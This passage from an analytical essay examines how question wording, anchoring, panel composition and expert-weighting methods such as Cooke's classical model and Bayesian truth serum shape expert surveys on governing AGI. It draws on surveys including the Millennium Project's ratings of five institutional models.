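The same comment shows that the participant was comparing each set of requirements with earlier ones. One panellist made a similar comparison between institutional models. This panellist doubted that narrow AI systems could tell whether an AGI had violated an ethical principle, but still judged the multi-stakeholder body "better than the other two". The other two were presumably the UN AGI agency and the computing centres, which came just before it on the questionnaire.

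If many participants compared each model with the previous one, a model would benefit from following a weak one. The multi-stakeholder body came straight after the computing centres, which had the lowest mean rating. In questionnaire order, the five means are 3.29, 3.07, 3.43, 3.16 and 3.26. They alternately fall and rise, as they might if participants made such comparisons. But five different numbers in random order alternate between rising and falling in 32 of 120 arrangements, or about 27% of the time, so the pattern is only weak evidence. Participants could also return to earlier questions and change their answers.

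The five models may have influenced participants' later suggestions. When the final question asked them to describe a model that would work, one participant was still responding to the organisers' idea, replying that a UN AI agency needed only one division, not two.

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer tried to avoid this problem in their 1964 study of long-range forecasting by starting with a blank questionnaire. According to Linstone and Turoff, Gordon and Helmer recognised that Delphi statements inevitably reflect the attitudes and knowledge of the people who write them. The Millennium Project had asked open questions in its first phase, but to a different group of experts.

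### Length and abstract language

The evidence is mixed on whether a longer description solves the problem by leaving less to the imagination. Salancik, Wenger and Helfer (1971) examined a Delphi on future uses of computers and compared the length of each statement with how closely the panel agreed on a date. They measured agreement in bits, the unit of information. If a panel could place an event in any of four periods, an even spread across all four would count as zero bits, an even split between two as one bit, and unanimity as two.

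Linstone and Turoff report that agreement was highest for statements of 20 to 25 words and lower for shorter and longer ones. Non-experts agreed more as the statements got longer, while experts agreed very closely on statements of moderate length and very little on long ones. Extra words reduced agreement on familiar uses of computers but increased it on unfamiliar ones.

An expert may find more to dispute in each added detail, while a non-expert may need the detail to understand the question. But Salancik and his colleagues used word count to measure an event's complexity, so experts may have disagreed about the longer statements because the events themselves were more complicated.

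All five of the Millennium Project's questions on institutional models were longer than 25 words. The table compares their length with the spread of their 1-to-5 ratings.

| Model, in questionnaire order | Words in the question | Standard deviation of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| UN AGI agency with other agencies | 27 | 1.11 |
| Supervised computing centres | 42 | 1.26 |
| Multi-stakeholder body with narrow AIs | 40 | 1.08 |
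| UN agency with two divisions | 30 | 1.19 |
| Decentralised AGI | 30 | 1.20 |

Of the two longest questions, one produced the most varied ratings and the other the least varied, so length cannot have been the main reason for the differences in agreement. The panel mixed AI specialists with diplomats and futurists, so if long questions increase disagreement among the specialists and reduce it among everyone else, the two effects could have cancelled out.

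In a much larger analysis, *Improving the question formulation in Delphi‐like surveys*, Markmann, Spickermann and colleagues (2021) used about 32,000 observations to study how abstract the language was. According to Steinbeis-SIBE, a German business school, these came from 33 Delphi studies over two years, with almost 2,000 experts from more than 50 countries. The researchers classified the wording with a linguistic model that separates concrete descriptions, such as "the inspector opened the cabinet", from abstract ones, such as "the inspector was thorough".

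Markmann and colleagues found that abstract language and long questions led to less extreme and less varied answers. They interpreted this as a loss of clarity in the experts' assessments. An organiser could easily mistake the smaller spread for consensus. If five experts do not understand what a "multi-stakeholder body" would do and all choose the middle of the scale, their matching ratings do not show that they agree about the institution.

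This differs from the 1971 result, in which longer statements made experts disagree more. That result came from one panel on one subject, and the panel gave dates, so the larger analysis deserves more weight. Even with 32,000 observations, though, the larger analysis does not rule out other explanations. The abstract questions may have covered subjects the experts knew less about, in which case concrete wording would not have made their answers more decisive.

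If the finding applies to AI institutions, it offers another explanation for the Millennium Project's "50/50" medians. Participants may have chosen the middle because they expected mediocre institutions, or because they had clear opinions about particular versions and the question didn't specify one.

### Similar wording with different scores

Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement with the 50 safety practices, while the analysis by Markmann and colleagues suggests that abstract wording makes answers less extreme. Both could be true, because more detail might have moved some respondents from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree" and given others a reason to object. Overall agreement would then depend on which group was larger.

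Two survey items had similar wording but covered different topics. On a scale from −2 to 2, the statement that AGI laboratories should implement security standards had a mean rating of 1.5, while the one on enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for identifying and handling risks, had a mean of 1.0. The form of the sentence therefore does not fully explain the ratings.

Respondents may have valued security more, but many seem not to have known what enterprise risk management was. Thirteen of the 51 (25.5%) answered "I don't know", compared with seven (13.7%) for security standards. The researchers had named two risk management frameworks as examples, but suspected that many respondents did not know those either. They concluded that they should have explained the idea more accessibly. We don't know how those 13 people would have rated the practice after a better explanation.

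The "I don't know" option at least revealed the problem. The Millennium Project's published ratings have no such category, so participants puzzled by a model had to skip it or choose one of the five ratings. The multi-stakeholder body had the fewest ratings, 179, compared with 190 for the two-division agency, so at least 11 people rated the agency but not the body. Some may have given up on a 40-word sentence containing the unusual word "TransInstitution". If all 11 had rated the body "very low", its mean would have fallen to 3.29, almost the same as the UN AGI agency's.

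Softer wording can make a proposal easier to accept. For most practices, Schuett and colleagues wrote that laboratories "should" do something, but they wrote that laboratories "should consider" offering models only through an interface the company controls. This statement had a mean rating of 1.2, and the researchers thought it might have scored even lower with the firmer wording, though they did not test both versions.

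### The group's answer as a second anchor

Anchoring is the influence of an initial number, label or description on a later judgement. Members of a Delphi panel first see the organisers' description and then the group's answer, which can act as a second anchor.

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer tested this in an exercise that, like rating an untried institution, had no correct answer. They report in Linstone and Turoff's handbook that members of a class rated nine goals for a hypothetical transport project from 1 to 9. After the first round, the organisers falsified the results for one of the goals, low construction and operating costs, to make the group seem to consider that goal much less important than the group actually did.

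In the second round, some participants lowered their ratings towards the false average. They then saw the real second-round results, which were higher than the false ones, and most of the change disappeared in the third round, though ratings stayed slightly lower than at the start. The researchers falsified the results for only one goal and had no comparison group, so something else could have caused the small lasting change, but the large temporary change is harder to explain without the false feedback.

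A real-time Delphi could produce a milder version of this effect without any deception, because the first few answers determine what later participants see.

Some evidence suggests that the real-time format is no worse in this respect than conventional rounds. Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues (2011), in *Validating an innovative real-time Delphi approach*, compared data from real-time and conventional studies. They looked separately at the effects of the starting conditions, the feedback and the way participants revised their answers, and found no significant differences between the formats.

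Both methods in their comparison show people the group's answer, so the comparison could detect only differences between the methods. If seeing that answer shifted ratings equally in both, the final results would match even though both had moved away from what people would have said alone. To measure this effect, researchers would need a third group that answered twice without feedback, as in Dalkey's experiment at RAND.

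A result of "no significant difference" can also come from having too few participants. Suppose researchers assign experts at random to the two formats, and their ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2. With 50 experts in each group, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 × √(2 ÷ 50), or 0.24 points. The study would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if the true difference were about 2.8 standard errors, or nearly 0.7 points. The Millennium Project's highest and lowest means were only 0.36 points apart. Detecting a format effect of that size would take about 175 experts in each group.

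### Fixing the meaning in advance

Organisers can try to prevent these problems by writing better questions. For their Delphi on football, Beiderbeck and colleagues held 17 sessions on the wording and then tested the statements on people who had not helped to write them. They also gave participants two arguments for and two against each statement, to encourage them to think about both sides and reduce anchoring. With this method, everyone rating the computing centres would have read about both equal access and lost profits. But the organisers still have to choose the arguments, and making one side's arguments stronger than the other's would create a new bias.

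*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* goes further in defining its terms. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts assessed 24 risks from AI rather than institutions, but here too a word such as "severe" could mean different things to different people. The researchers used a Delphi partly to reduce disagreement that came only from misunderstood definitions.

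The experts used a rubric that defined five levels of severity for ten areas of harm. "Catastrophic", for example, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable for intangible harms, such as the global collapse of democracy. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels, so that a rating in the middle could not be confused with uncertainty.

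The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks under two scenarios covering the next five years. In "business as usual", governments and companies took no additional measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they made sensible, cost-effective efforts. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, but only five remained above 10% with the mitigations.

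These counts depend on the rubric. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in its definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line. After a pilot test, they raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. Suppose an expert saw an 8% chance of losses above $100 billion and a 6% chance of losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. On financial losses alone, the chance of catastrophe would be 14% with the old threshold and 8% with the new one.

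The change also left a gap in the scale. "Severe" losses ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion had no category. The researchers acknowledged that the definitions might not be equivalent across areas of harm, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The clearest case of ratings following the description was AI welfare. None of the ten areas covered harm to an AI, so the researchers told experts to use the human rights column and adjust it. Several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about this framing rather than a view of how important the risk was. The researchers left these ratings out of their main charts and cautioned against taking the low scores to mean the risk was unimportant.

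The scenarios were less precise than the rubric. The researchers considered defining the mitigations by their cost, such as a percentage of GDP, but worried that the number would anchor the experts without meaning much to them. They kept the description short and accepted that experts might imagine different policies. The experts estimated that the mitigations would lower the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities from about 22% to 12%, but nobody knows which policies they had in mind.

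A rubric for institutions would need to define "effective" in terms of observable results. For the computing centres, a high rating might mean that inspectors would discover nine out of ten large unauthorised training runs within a month. Experts could still disagree about whether inspectors would find that many, but they would agree on what the rating meant. The organisers would have to publish the definition with the result, because the same centre might deserve a low rating if the standard were 99 out of 100.

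### Randomising the description

Clear definitions reduce the influence of wording on ratings, but only an experiment can measure how much influence remains. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the features of proposed regulation in a conjoint experiment. Researchers could vary the features of one institution in the same way, while also varying how they describe it.

For the computing centres, each expert would receive one of four versions of a fact sheet, all with the same members, budget and voting rules. Half the fact sheets would allow inspectors to enter any site, and the other half would require the host government's permission. In each half, an equal number would begin with the restrictions on chips and with the equal access rights, but all would contain both. The results might look like these invented means on a five-point scale.

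| Description | Inspectors need permission | Inspectors can enter any site | Effect of stronger inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with restrictions | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Begins with access rights | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Effect of the description | 0.6 | 0.6 | |

Here, the order of the sentences in the description affects the ratings more than whether inspectors can enter without permission, so anyone comparing the centres with another institution would have reason to distrust a gap of half a point. If the description had an effect of 0.1 and inspection 0.8, the ratings would mostly reflect the institution.

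Reordering the same facts is a cleaner test than changing a name. If researchers replaced "a UN agency" with "an international agency", experts might reasonably infer different members or powers, so the two descriptions would no longer refer to the same institution. Researchers could still test the name if both versions of the fact sheet specified the same members and powers.

The experiment would need more experts than most panels have. If ratings within each version have a standard deviation of 1.2, a panel of 180 would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.5 points. A panel that size would probably detect the effect of the description shown in the table, but could easily miss the effect of inspection. Detecting an effect of 0.4 points would take about 280 experts, and detecting a 0.4-point difference in the description's effect between the two kinds of inspection would take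 about 1,130.

A study of several institutions should also present them in random order and record each expert's first answer before revealing the group's. The organisers could then show the group's answer to a random half of the panel and invite everyone to revise. They could also ask what powers the experts thought the inspectors had, because an expert who received the strong version but remembered the weak one would have rated a different institution from the one on the fact sheet.

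## Whether a different panel would give a different ranking

A good fact sheet can describe the same institution to every expert, but organisers still have to choose the experts. In medicine, they can look for doctors who have treated the disease. Nobody has run an AGI agency, so organisers have to decide what other experience is close enough.

For the supervised computing centres, a chip designer could judge whether inspectors would recognise a disguised shipment, and a diplomat could judge whether governments would let the inspectors in. An international lawyer might spot a loophole in the treaty, and a scholar of institutions might know how often similar agencies have lost their funding. Employees of AI companies probably know best how a company could evade the rules, but they have a stake in the answer. Since none of these people is an expert on the whole question, the panel's average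 depends on how many of each the organisers recruit.

Organisers usually choose panellists using rough signs of expertise. Schuett and colleagues considered publications and roles at relevant organisations. Ojanen and colleagues invited people who had published on AI policy or worked on it in the EU institutions. Both approaches favour people who already work on AI. Schuett and colleagues suggested that future surveys include specialists from aviation and nuclear safety, and people earlier in their careers. A former aviation inspector might know little about language models, but would have seen how an international safety system works in practice.

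### Who answered the Millennium Project

The Millennium Project recruited people from many countries through its branches and contacts, but the number from each country depended on where the organisation had active members. Its published list names about 210 participants, including 12 in Bulgaria and 11 in South Korea, but only five in Germany and two in India. Italy has 18 and China has 17.

Some participants also knew one another. Five worked for the same Spanish firm, LKS, and at least six gave the Millennium Project or its Mexican branch as their affiliation. Colleagues often share sources and assumptions, so five answers from one firm probably contain less information than five from strangers.

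The list includes one Microsoft employee but nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. It describes two people as international lawyers, two as science fiction authors and none as a diplomat, although many entries give no occupation. So the panel included few of the people who would have to negotiate or comply with an AGI treaty.

Europeans made up 39% of the panel, North Americans 22%, Latin Americans 19%, Asians 17% and Africans 3%. These shares probably describe the people who signed in rather than those who answered, because the four largest match whole numbers of people out of 306 but not out of any total up to 229. Of those who stated their gender, 76% were men. Schuett and colleagues found no significant differences between men and women in their survey. This is weak evidence that the imbalance mattered less than it might seem, because their sample was small and their questions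 were different.

Many people also dropped out. About a third of those who signed in answered no questions, and the organisers thought they had just wanted to see the proposals. That may be true of many, but others may have left because they thought all five models were hopeless.

The missing ratings could have changed the ranking. Of the 229 people who answered at least one question, 50 did not rate the multi-stakeholder body and 39 did not rate the UN agency with two divisions. The table shows how far their ratings could have moved the top-two shares.

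| Model | Share among those who rated it | If none of the others had rated it highly | If all of the others had rated it highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder body | 50% | 39% | 61% |
| UN agency with two divisions | 41% | 34% | 51% |

These are the most extreme possibilities, and the truth is probably much closer to the first column. But the ranges overlap, so we cannot tell from the published ratings which of the two models the full group of 229 people would have preferred.

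### Two panels on the UN

Two of the surveys asked about the UN. In the Millennium Project's survey, the UN AGI agency came second of the five models, with a top-two share of 46%. The Demos Helsinki panel was much less enthusiastic about the UN when it rated the importance of five forums for global cooperation on AI.

| Forum | Mean importance, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Cooperation on technical standards | 3.63 |
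| International agreements and treaties | 3.58 |
| A new scientific body for AI | 3.42 |
| A network of AI safety institutes | 3.37 |
| Wide multi-stakeholder cooperation through the UN system | 2.79 |

The Millennium Project asked its panel how effective a new agency would be if it existed, while Ojanen and colleagues asked European AI policy specialists how important cooperation through the existing UN system could be. Someone could think that the current system is too slow to matter much and that a new agency with its own staff and powers would work well. The different answers therefore don't show that the European specialists trust the UN less than the Millennium Project's more international panel did, although that may well be true.

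The two panels also compared the UN option with different alternatives. The Demos Helsinki panel could compare it with standards bodies and treaties that already operate, while the Millennium Project's participants compared a UN agency with four other untried models. An expert with the same opinion of the UN might therefore have rated it more favourably on the Millennium Project's questionnaire.

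Even within the Demos Helsinki study, the panel's answers depended on what it was asked. In the first round, most of the panel considered a statement on robust global instruments desirable. That statement gave the UN as an example of how to establish them, yet the UN came last in the second round. Most second-round participants had also taken part in the first, so a change of membership is unlikely to explain the whole contrast. Participants could want strong global governance while doubting that the UN system would deliver it. Ojanen and colleagues report that the panel thought global citizen participation might require an entirely new intergovernmental organisation, given the UN's deficiencies.

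The difference would be uncertain even if the questions had been identical. The UN AGI agency's mean rating was 3.29, half a point above the 2.79 for UN cooperation. With only 19 people on the Demos Helsinki panel, the standard error of this gap is √(1.11² ÷ 184 + 1.08² ÷ 19), or about 0.26. The gap is therefore 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. To find out whether the panels really disagree, researchers would have to give both the same description, scale and list of alternatives.

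Ojanen and colleagues warned that having so few participants from industry might have made their panel more confident in formal regulation. Only one participant in the second round worked in industry, and 80% of respondents disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself. A panel with more company staff might have been less opposed to self-regulation, though some of them might also have wanted binding rules that applied to their competitors.

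### Laboratories, academia and civil society

Schuett and colleagues gave people from different sectors the same questionnaire, which makes their answers easier to compare. Respondents from AGI laboratories were the most supportive of the 50 safety practices, giving them an average rating of 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 from civil society and 1.16 from academia.

The researchers found that the laboratory respondents' ratings were significantly higher than those of the other two groups, but advised caution because the groups had only 25, 13 and 13 members. Another reason for caution is that their test treated every rating as a separate observation, although each person gave about 45. Someone who is generous on one question is likely to be generous on the next, so 45 ratings from one person provide much less information about a sector than single ratings from 45 people.

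The gap of 0.38 between laboratories and academia looks less certain if each person counts once. If individuals' average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.5 within each sector, the standard error would be 0.5 × √(1 ÷ 25 + 1 ÷ 13), or about 0.17, and the gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error would be about 0.21 and the gap would not be significant.

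The group sizes are also in doubt. The test statistic counts pairs of ratings, one from each group. Groups of 25 and 13 people rating 50 practices could produce at most 812,500 pairs (1,250 × 650), but the statistic for laboratories and civil society is 1,106,715. Respondents could choose more than one sector, so the researchers may have counted some people more than once.

A different mix of sectors would change the ranking only if the sectors preferred different practices, because a general difference in how generously they scored would raise or lower every practice together. There are some signs that their preferences did differ. Laboratory respondents gave a mean of 0.5 to notifying a government body before deploying a powerful model, compared with 1.5 in academia and 1.0 in civil society. They also gave less support to pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities, with a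 mean of 1.4 compared with 1.9 for everyone else. But they gave more support to letting independent researchers examine deployed models.

None of the differences on individual practices was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the survey could have missed quite large disagreements.

### Panels of doctors rating the same treatments

Medical researchers have tested the effect of panel membership more directly. In the appropriateness method, which RAND developed with the University of California, Los Angeles, nine clinicians read descriptions of hypothetical patients. For each patient, they rate on a scale from 1 to 9 whether a procedure's benefits would outweigh its risks, first alone and then after meeting as a group.

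*Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter et al., 1995) compared two panels that rated the appropriateness of spinal manipulation for low back pain. One consisted only of chiropractors, who use the treatment, and the other mixed chiropractors with medical doctors. The chiropractors' panel rated 1,570 situations (Shekelle, Adams and colleagues, 1992, *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back Pain*). Both panels rated manipulation inappropriate more often than appropriate, so the chiropractors did not simply endorse their own treatment, but they were more likely than the mixed panel to rate it appropriate.

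Coulter and colleagues concluded that a panel's composition clearly influences its ratings. But they had only one panel of each kind, so part of the difference could have come from the particular nine people on each. Researchers need to compare panels with the same mix of specialties to estimate how much the choice of individuals might matter.

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) made that comparison in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*. They asked medical specialty societies to nominate experts, then randomly drew three panels of nine, with similar mixes of specialties, for each of two procedures: coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. The three panels for each procedure independently rated the same situations.

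| Judgement | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa for all three panels |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary revascularisation is inappropriate | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Coronary revascularisation is necessary | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70–88% | 0.51 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It can be modest even when two panels agree on 95% of cases. If each panel picked 5% of the cases at random and called them inappropriate, the two would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of cases, mostly ones that neither had picked. Agreement of 95% is only about halfway from 90.5% to 100%, so kappa would be (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.47.

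The remaining disagreement had large effects when the researchers applied each panel's judgements to the records of real patients. The proportion of operations classed as inappropriate could be twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's, a variation of 100%, while the proportion classed as necessary varied by only 20%. Shekelle and colleagues thought the method could help compare groups of patients but should not by itself decide one patient's treatment.

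The panels agreed less on hysterectomy, where the clinical trial evidence was weaker. If weak evidence leaves more room for personal judgement, panels on AI institutions might differ even more, since they have no trials to draw on. They also rate far fewer items. A medical panel that misjudges some of its many situations may still produce a useful overall pattern, but moving one institution up or down a place in a ranking of five could change the recommendation.

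The Millennium Project's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the ranking might depend on which participants happened to be chosen. The multi-stakeholder body scored 0.36 points higher than the computing centres. If panels of nine were drawn at random from the people who rated the models, the standard error of that gap would be √((1.08² + 1.26²) ÷ 9), or about 0.55, and the centres would come out ahead roughly a quarter of the time. With panels of 60, they would come out ahead about one time in 20. The calculation assumes that the two ratings are unrelated and that every panel is recruited in the same way, so it doesn't show the effect of choosing another kind of expert.

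### Whether people favour their own field

The chiropractors' result was not unusual. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) examined 22 medical studies that compared members of the same group and 30 that compared different groups. Practitioners who performed a procedure tended to consider it more appropriate than those who did not. People whose work would be assessed against performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were.

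Apart from specialty, Hutchings and Raine found little general evidence about which characteristics of panel members mattered, and no clear pattern between countries. Nationality probably matters more when a panel is judging an international AI agency. Doctors in two countries can agree about an operation without either country gaining power over the other, but a treaty on AI chips might benefit some governments at the expense of others.

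By analogy, UN officials might be too hopeful about UN agencies, and treaty lawyers about treaties. Company staff might be too critical of an agency that would supervise their work. But experience can also justify such differences, so we can't tell from the gap alone which group is right. A lawyer who has drafted many treaties, for example, may know ways around an obstacle that others consider fatal.

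The laboratory respondents in Schuett's survey only partly fit the medical pattern. They were the most supportive of the safety practices overall, although those practices would bind their employers. Their lower support for notifying governments fits the pattern better. The high overall support is possibly because the survey targeted people with expertise in AGI safety and governance, who may have wanted stricter practices than their colleagues did. Sales managers or engineers from the same companies might have answered quite differently.

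Hutchings and Raine preferred panels with several specialties because these can consider a wider range of opinions. Mixing specialties prevents one profession from deciding everything, but organisers still have to choose the proportion of each.

### Changing the ranking without changing anyone's mind

Those proportions can decide the ranking. In the survey of safety practices, for example, laboratory respondents preferred letting rival laboratories scrutinise powerful models to notifying a government body, while respondents from academia and civil society had the opposite preference.

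| Group | Scrutiny by rival laboratories | Notifying a government body |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Academia | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Civil society | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| All three, weighted by 25, 13 and 13 members | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| All three, if laboratories made up 70% | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Laboratory staff made up about half of the actual sample, and notification ranked above scrutiny. If they had made up 70%, with the other two groups sharing the rest equally, scrutiny would have ranked higher without anyone changing a rating. The order changes when laboratory staff reach about 59% of the panel, which could easily happen if a few more of them reply and a few academics do not.

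The group averages are uncertain, especially for scrutiny. Only about 39 people answered that question, and seven of them said they did not know. The figures show that a reversal is possible, but not that the sectors have opposite preferences.

Even the clearest result in the Millennium Project's ranking, the multi-stakeholder body's lead over the computing centres, could reverse in a similar way. The organisers did not publish ratings by profession, so the next table uses hypothetical ones. In the first row, AI specialists make up a quarter of the panel and give the centres an average of 4 and the multi-stakeholder body an average of 3. The second row shows the averages everyone else would have to give to produce the published means.

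| | Multi-stakeholder body | Supervised computing centres |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists (invented) | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Everyone else | 3.57 | 2.76 |
| Panel with one-quarter specialists (published means) | 3.43 | 3.07 |
| Panel with one-half specialists | 3.29 | 3.38 |

The two models swap places in the ranking once specialists make up about 45% of the panel. If the specialists had agreed with everyone else about which model was better, changing their share of the panel could not have reversed the order. Readers therefore need to know how each group voted as well as how many members it had.

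Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. They can do this because they know the makeup of the population from a census or an electoral register. No such register exists for experts on AGI institutions. Weighting regions by population would give Africans nearly a fifth of the influence, but in the Millennium Project that share would rest on about nine people. Giving more weight to countries that make advanced chips would reflect whose cooperation the computing centres need, but it would leave most of the world with little say.

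Each of these choices addresses a different question, so organisers would do better to publish each group's ratings separately before combining them. They could merge small groups to protect anonymity. Readers could then try other weights and see which rankings stay the same. If AI specialists, diplomats and lawyers all put the same institution first, it would stay first however those groups were weighted.

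## Whether anything can stand in for a track record

Organisers who don't want to weight experts by profession could weight them by accuracy, but they can't measure how accurate experts are about untried institutions. This was Sackman's main complaint about Delphi. Researchers have tried to get around this by testing experts on related questions, scoring them against other people's answers, and asking about nearer events whose outcomes will soon be known.

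One question can test all of these methods. Suppose governments create an international AI inspectorate, and a company in a member country secretly trains a model that the treaty bans. Would the inspectorate detect the violation within a year?

### Cooke's classical model

In 1988, Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed what he later called the classical model. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known method for evaluating experts' performance when combining their answers. Experts answer the target questions and a set of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Each expert's performance on the seed questions determines how much weight their answers to the target questions get.

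Colson and Cooke (2018) explain the scoring in *Expert Elicitation*. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, with a 5% chance that the value falls below the range and a 5% chance that it falls above. For the inspectorate, an expert might give a median of 14 months until detection and a range of 2 to 60 months.

The calibration score measures how well an expert's ranges match the true answers to the seed questions. If the expert is well calibrated, about one true answer in ten should fall outside the ranges. On ten seed questions, three or more would fall outside about 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time.

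The full score also depends on whether the true values inside the range fall above or below the median. This creates four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The organisers add up s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals and multiply by 2N, where s is the observed share in each interval, p is the expected share and N is the number of seed questions. They then use a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to approximate the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least that large by chance. This probability is the score, which runs from 0 to 1, with higher being better.

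The information score is higher for narrower ranges, since an expert who always answers "between one month and fifty years" is of little use. The organisers multiply each expert's two scores and give no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off. They then divide each remaining product by the total so that the weights add up to 100%.

In this invented example, three experts have answered ten seed questions and the cut-off is 0.05.

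| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Chance of detection within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.415 | 57% | 40% |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.310 | 43% | 60% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0.003 | 0% | 95% |

A simple average gives a 65% chance of detection, while the weighted average gives 49%. C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them. Narrow ranges rarely make up for poor calibration, because information scores usually differ by a factor of about three within a panel, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

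A and B differ on only one seed question, yet B's calibration score is less than half of A's. Most studies use about ten seed questions. A participant in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, estimates in *the forecasting proficiency test* that distinguishing consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes around 100 questions. Ten questions can expose someone as overconfident as C, but they are a weak basis for preferring A to B.

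Experts like C are common. In 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, only 87 of about 320 experts, all established in their fields, had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Colson and Cooke also describe a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched their experience and publications but not their performance. This is a problem for organisers of AI surveys, who usually choose people by their publications and positions.

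### Whether the weights improve the answer

Weighting beat a simple average in 32 of the 33 studies when researchers tested both on the seed questions that had set the weights, but that test is partly circular. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore used some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, weighting won in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result like that would occur about once in a thousand times.

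The weighted combinations' advantage came from narrower ranges. They scored about twice as high on information as the simple averages but only about 75% as high on calibration. A government might prefer the weights if it wanted a precise estimate of the inspectorate's chances, but it could reasonably prefer the simple average if it mainly wanted to avoid a bad surprise.

Earlier reviews had conflicting results. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could have been chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

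Colson and Cooke object that removing a question gives too much weight to the experts who answered it badly. Suppose one expert puts a coin's chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. If the coin lands heads and tails equally often, they deserve equal weight. But if the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight. Their combined forecast then gives the removed tail a 32% chance instead of 50%. The objection is sound, although Cooke is defending his own method.

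Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) counted 49 studies since 2006, with 516 experts and 6,508 answers to seed questions. But researchers rarely learn the answers to the target questions, so nearly all of this evidence is about whether performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others.

### Seed questions for an inspectorate

The result is more likely to carry over to the target if the seed questions closely resemble it. Colson and Cooke advise against almanac questions because experts do no better on them than other people, and because experts' scores on them do not predict how well they answer questions in their own field.

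A study of the Great Lakes had well-matched seed questions even though nobody could observe its target. Nine experts estimated what fishing and other benefits of the lakes would be worth if the St Lawrence Seaway had never opened and ships had not brought in invasive species. They also answered 13 seed questions about the actual fishing, wildlife watching and water costs in 2006, before US agencies had released the figures.

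The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion, and only two experts received any weight. The weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for the simple average. The two methods gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the simple average's ranges were 34% wider.

The Great Lakes already have invasive species, so the experts could start from the real lakes and imagine one change. Experts judging an AI inspectorate have no existing version to start from. The most similar existing bodies are probably the inspectorates for nuclear material, chemical weapons and aviation. Organisers could ask the experts how many months passed before inspectors first visited an undeclared site, or what share of inspectors' requests for access governments refused last year. If the figures had not yet been published, the experts could not look them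 up.

These questions would probably identify overconfident experts. They would be less useful for estimating a detection rate, because an inspectorate's records leave out violations that nobody discovered. Suppose inspectors found eight violations within a year and two more later. Based on the records, they appear to detect 80% within a year, but if another ten violations stayed hidden, the true rate is 40%.

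Covert tests would avoid this problem. An inspectorate could hide a sample of forbidden material or an unauthorised computing job from its own staff, and would then know how many of its tests they missed. But a government with a secret laboratory would probably try harder than the testers to avoid detection, and change its methods as it learned what inspectors looked for. Colson and Cooke cite a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. If so, seed questions could remove the overconfident experts without leaving anyone who knew the answer.

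### Bayesian truth serum

Other methods don't need known answers. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed Bayesian truth serum, in which people answer a question and also predict how everyone else will answer. They earn points for choosing an answer that is more common than the group predicted, and for predicting accurately.

Suppose 100 experts say whether the inspectorate would detect the violation within a year. All of them predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Each expert who said yes earns ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or 0.47 points, and each who said no loses 0.22, since ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) is −0.22. Everyone also loses about 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction.

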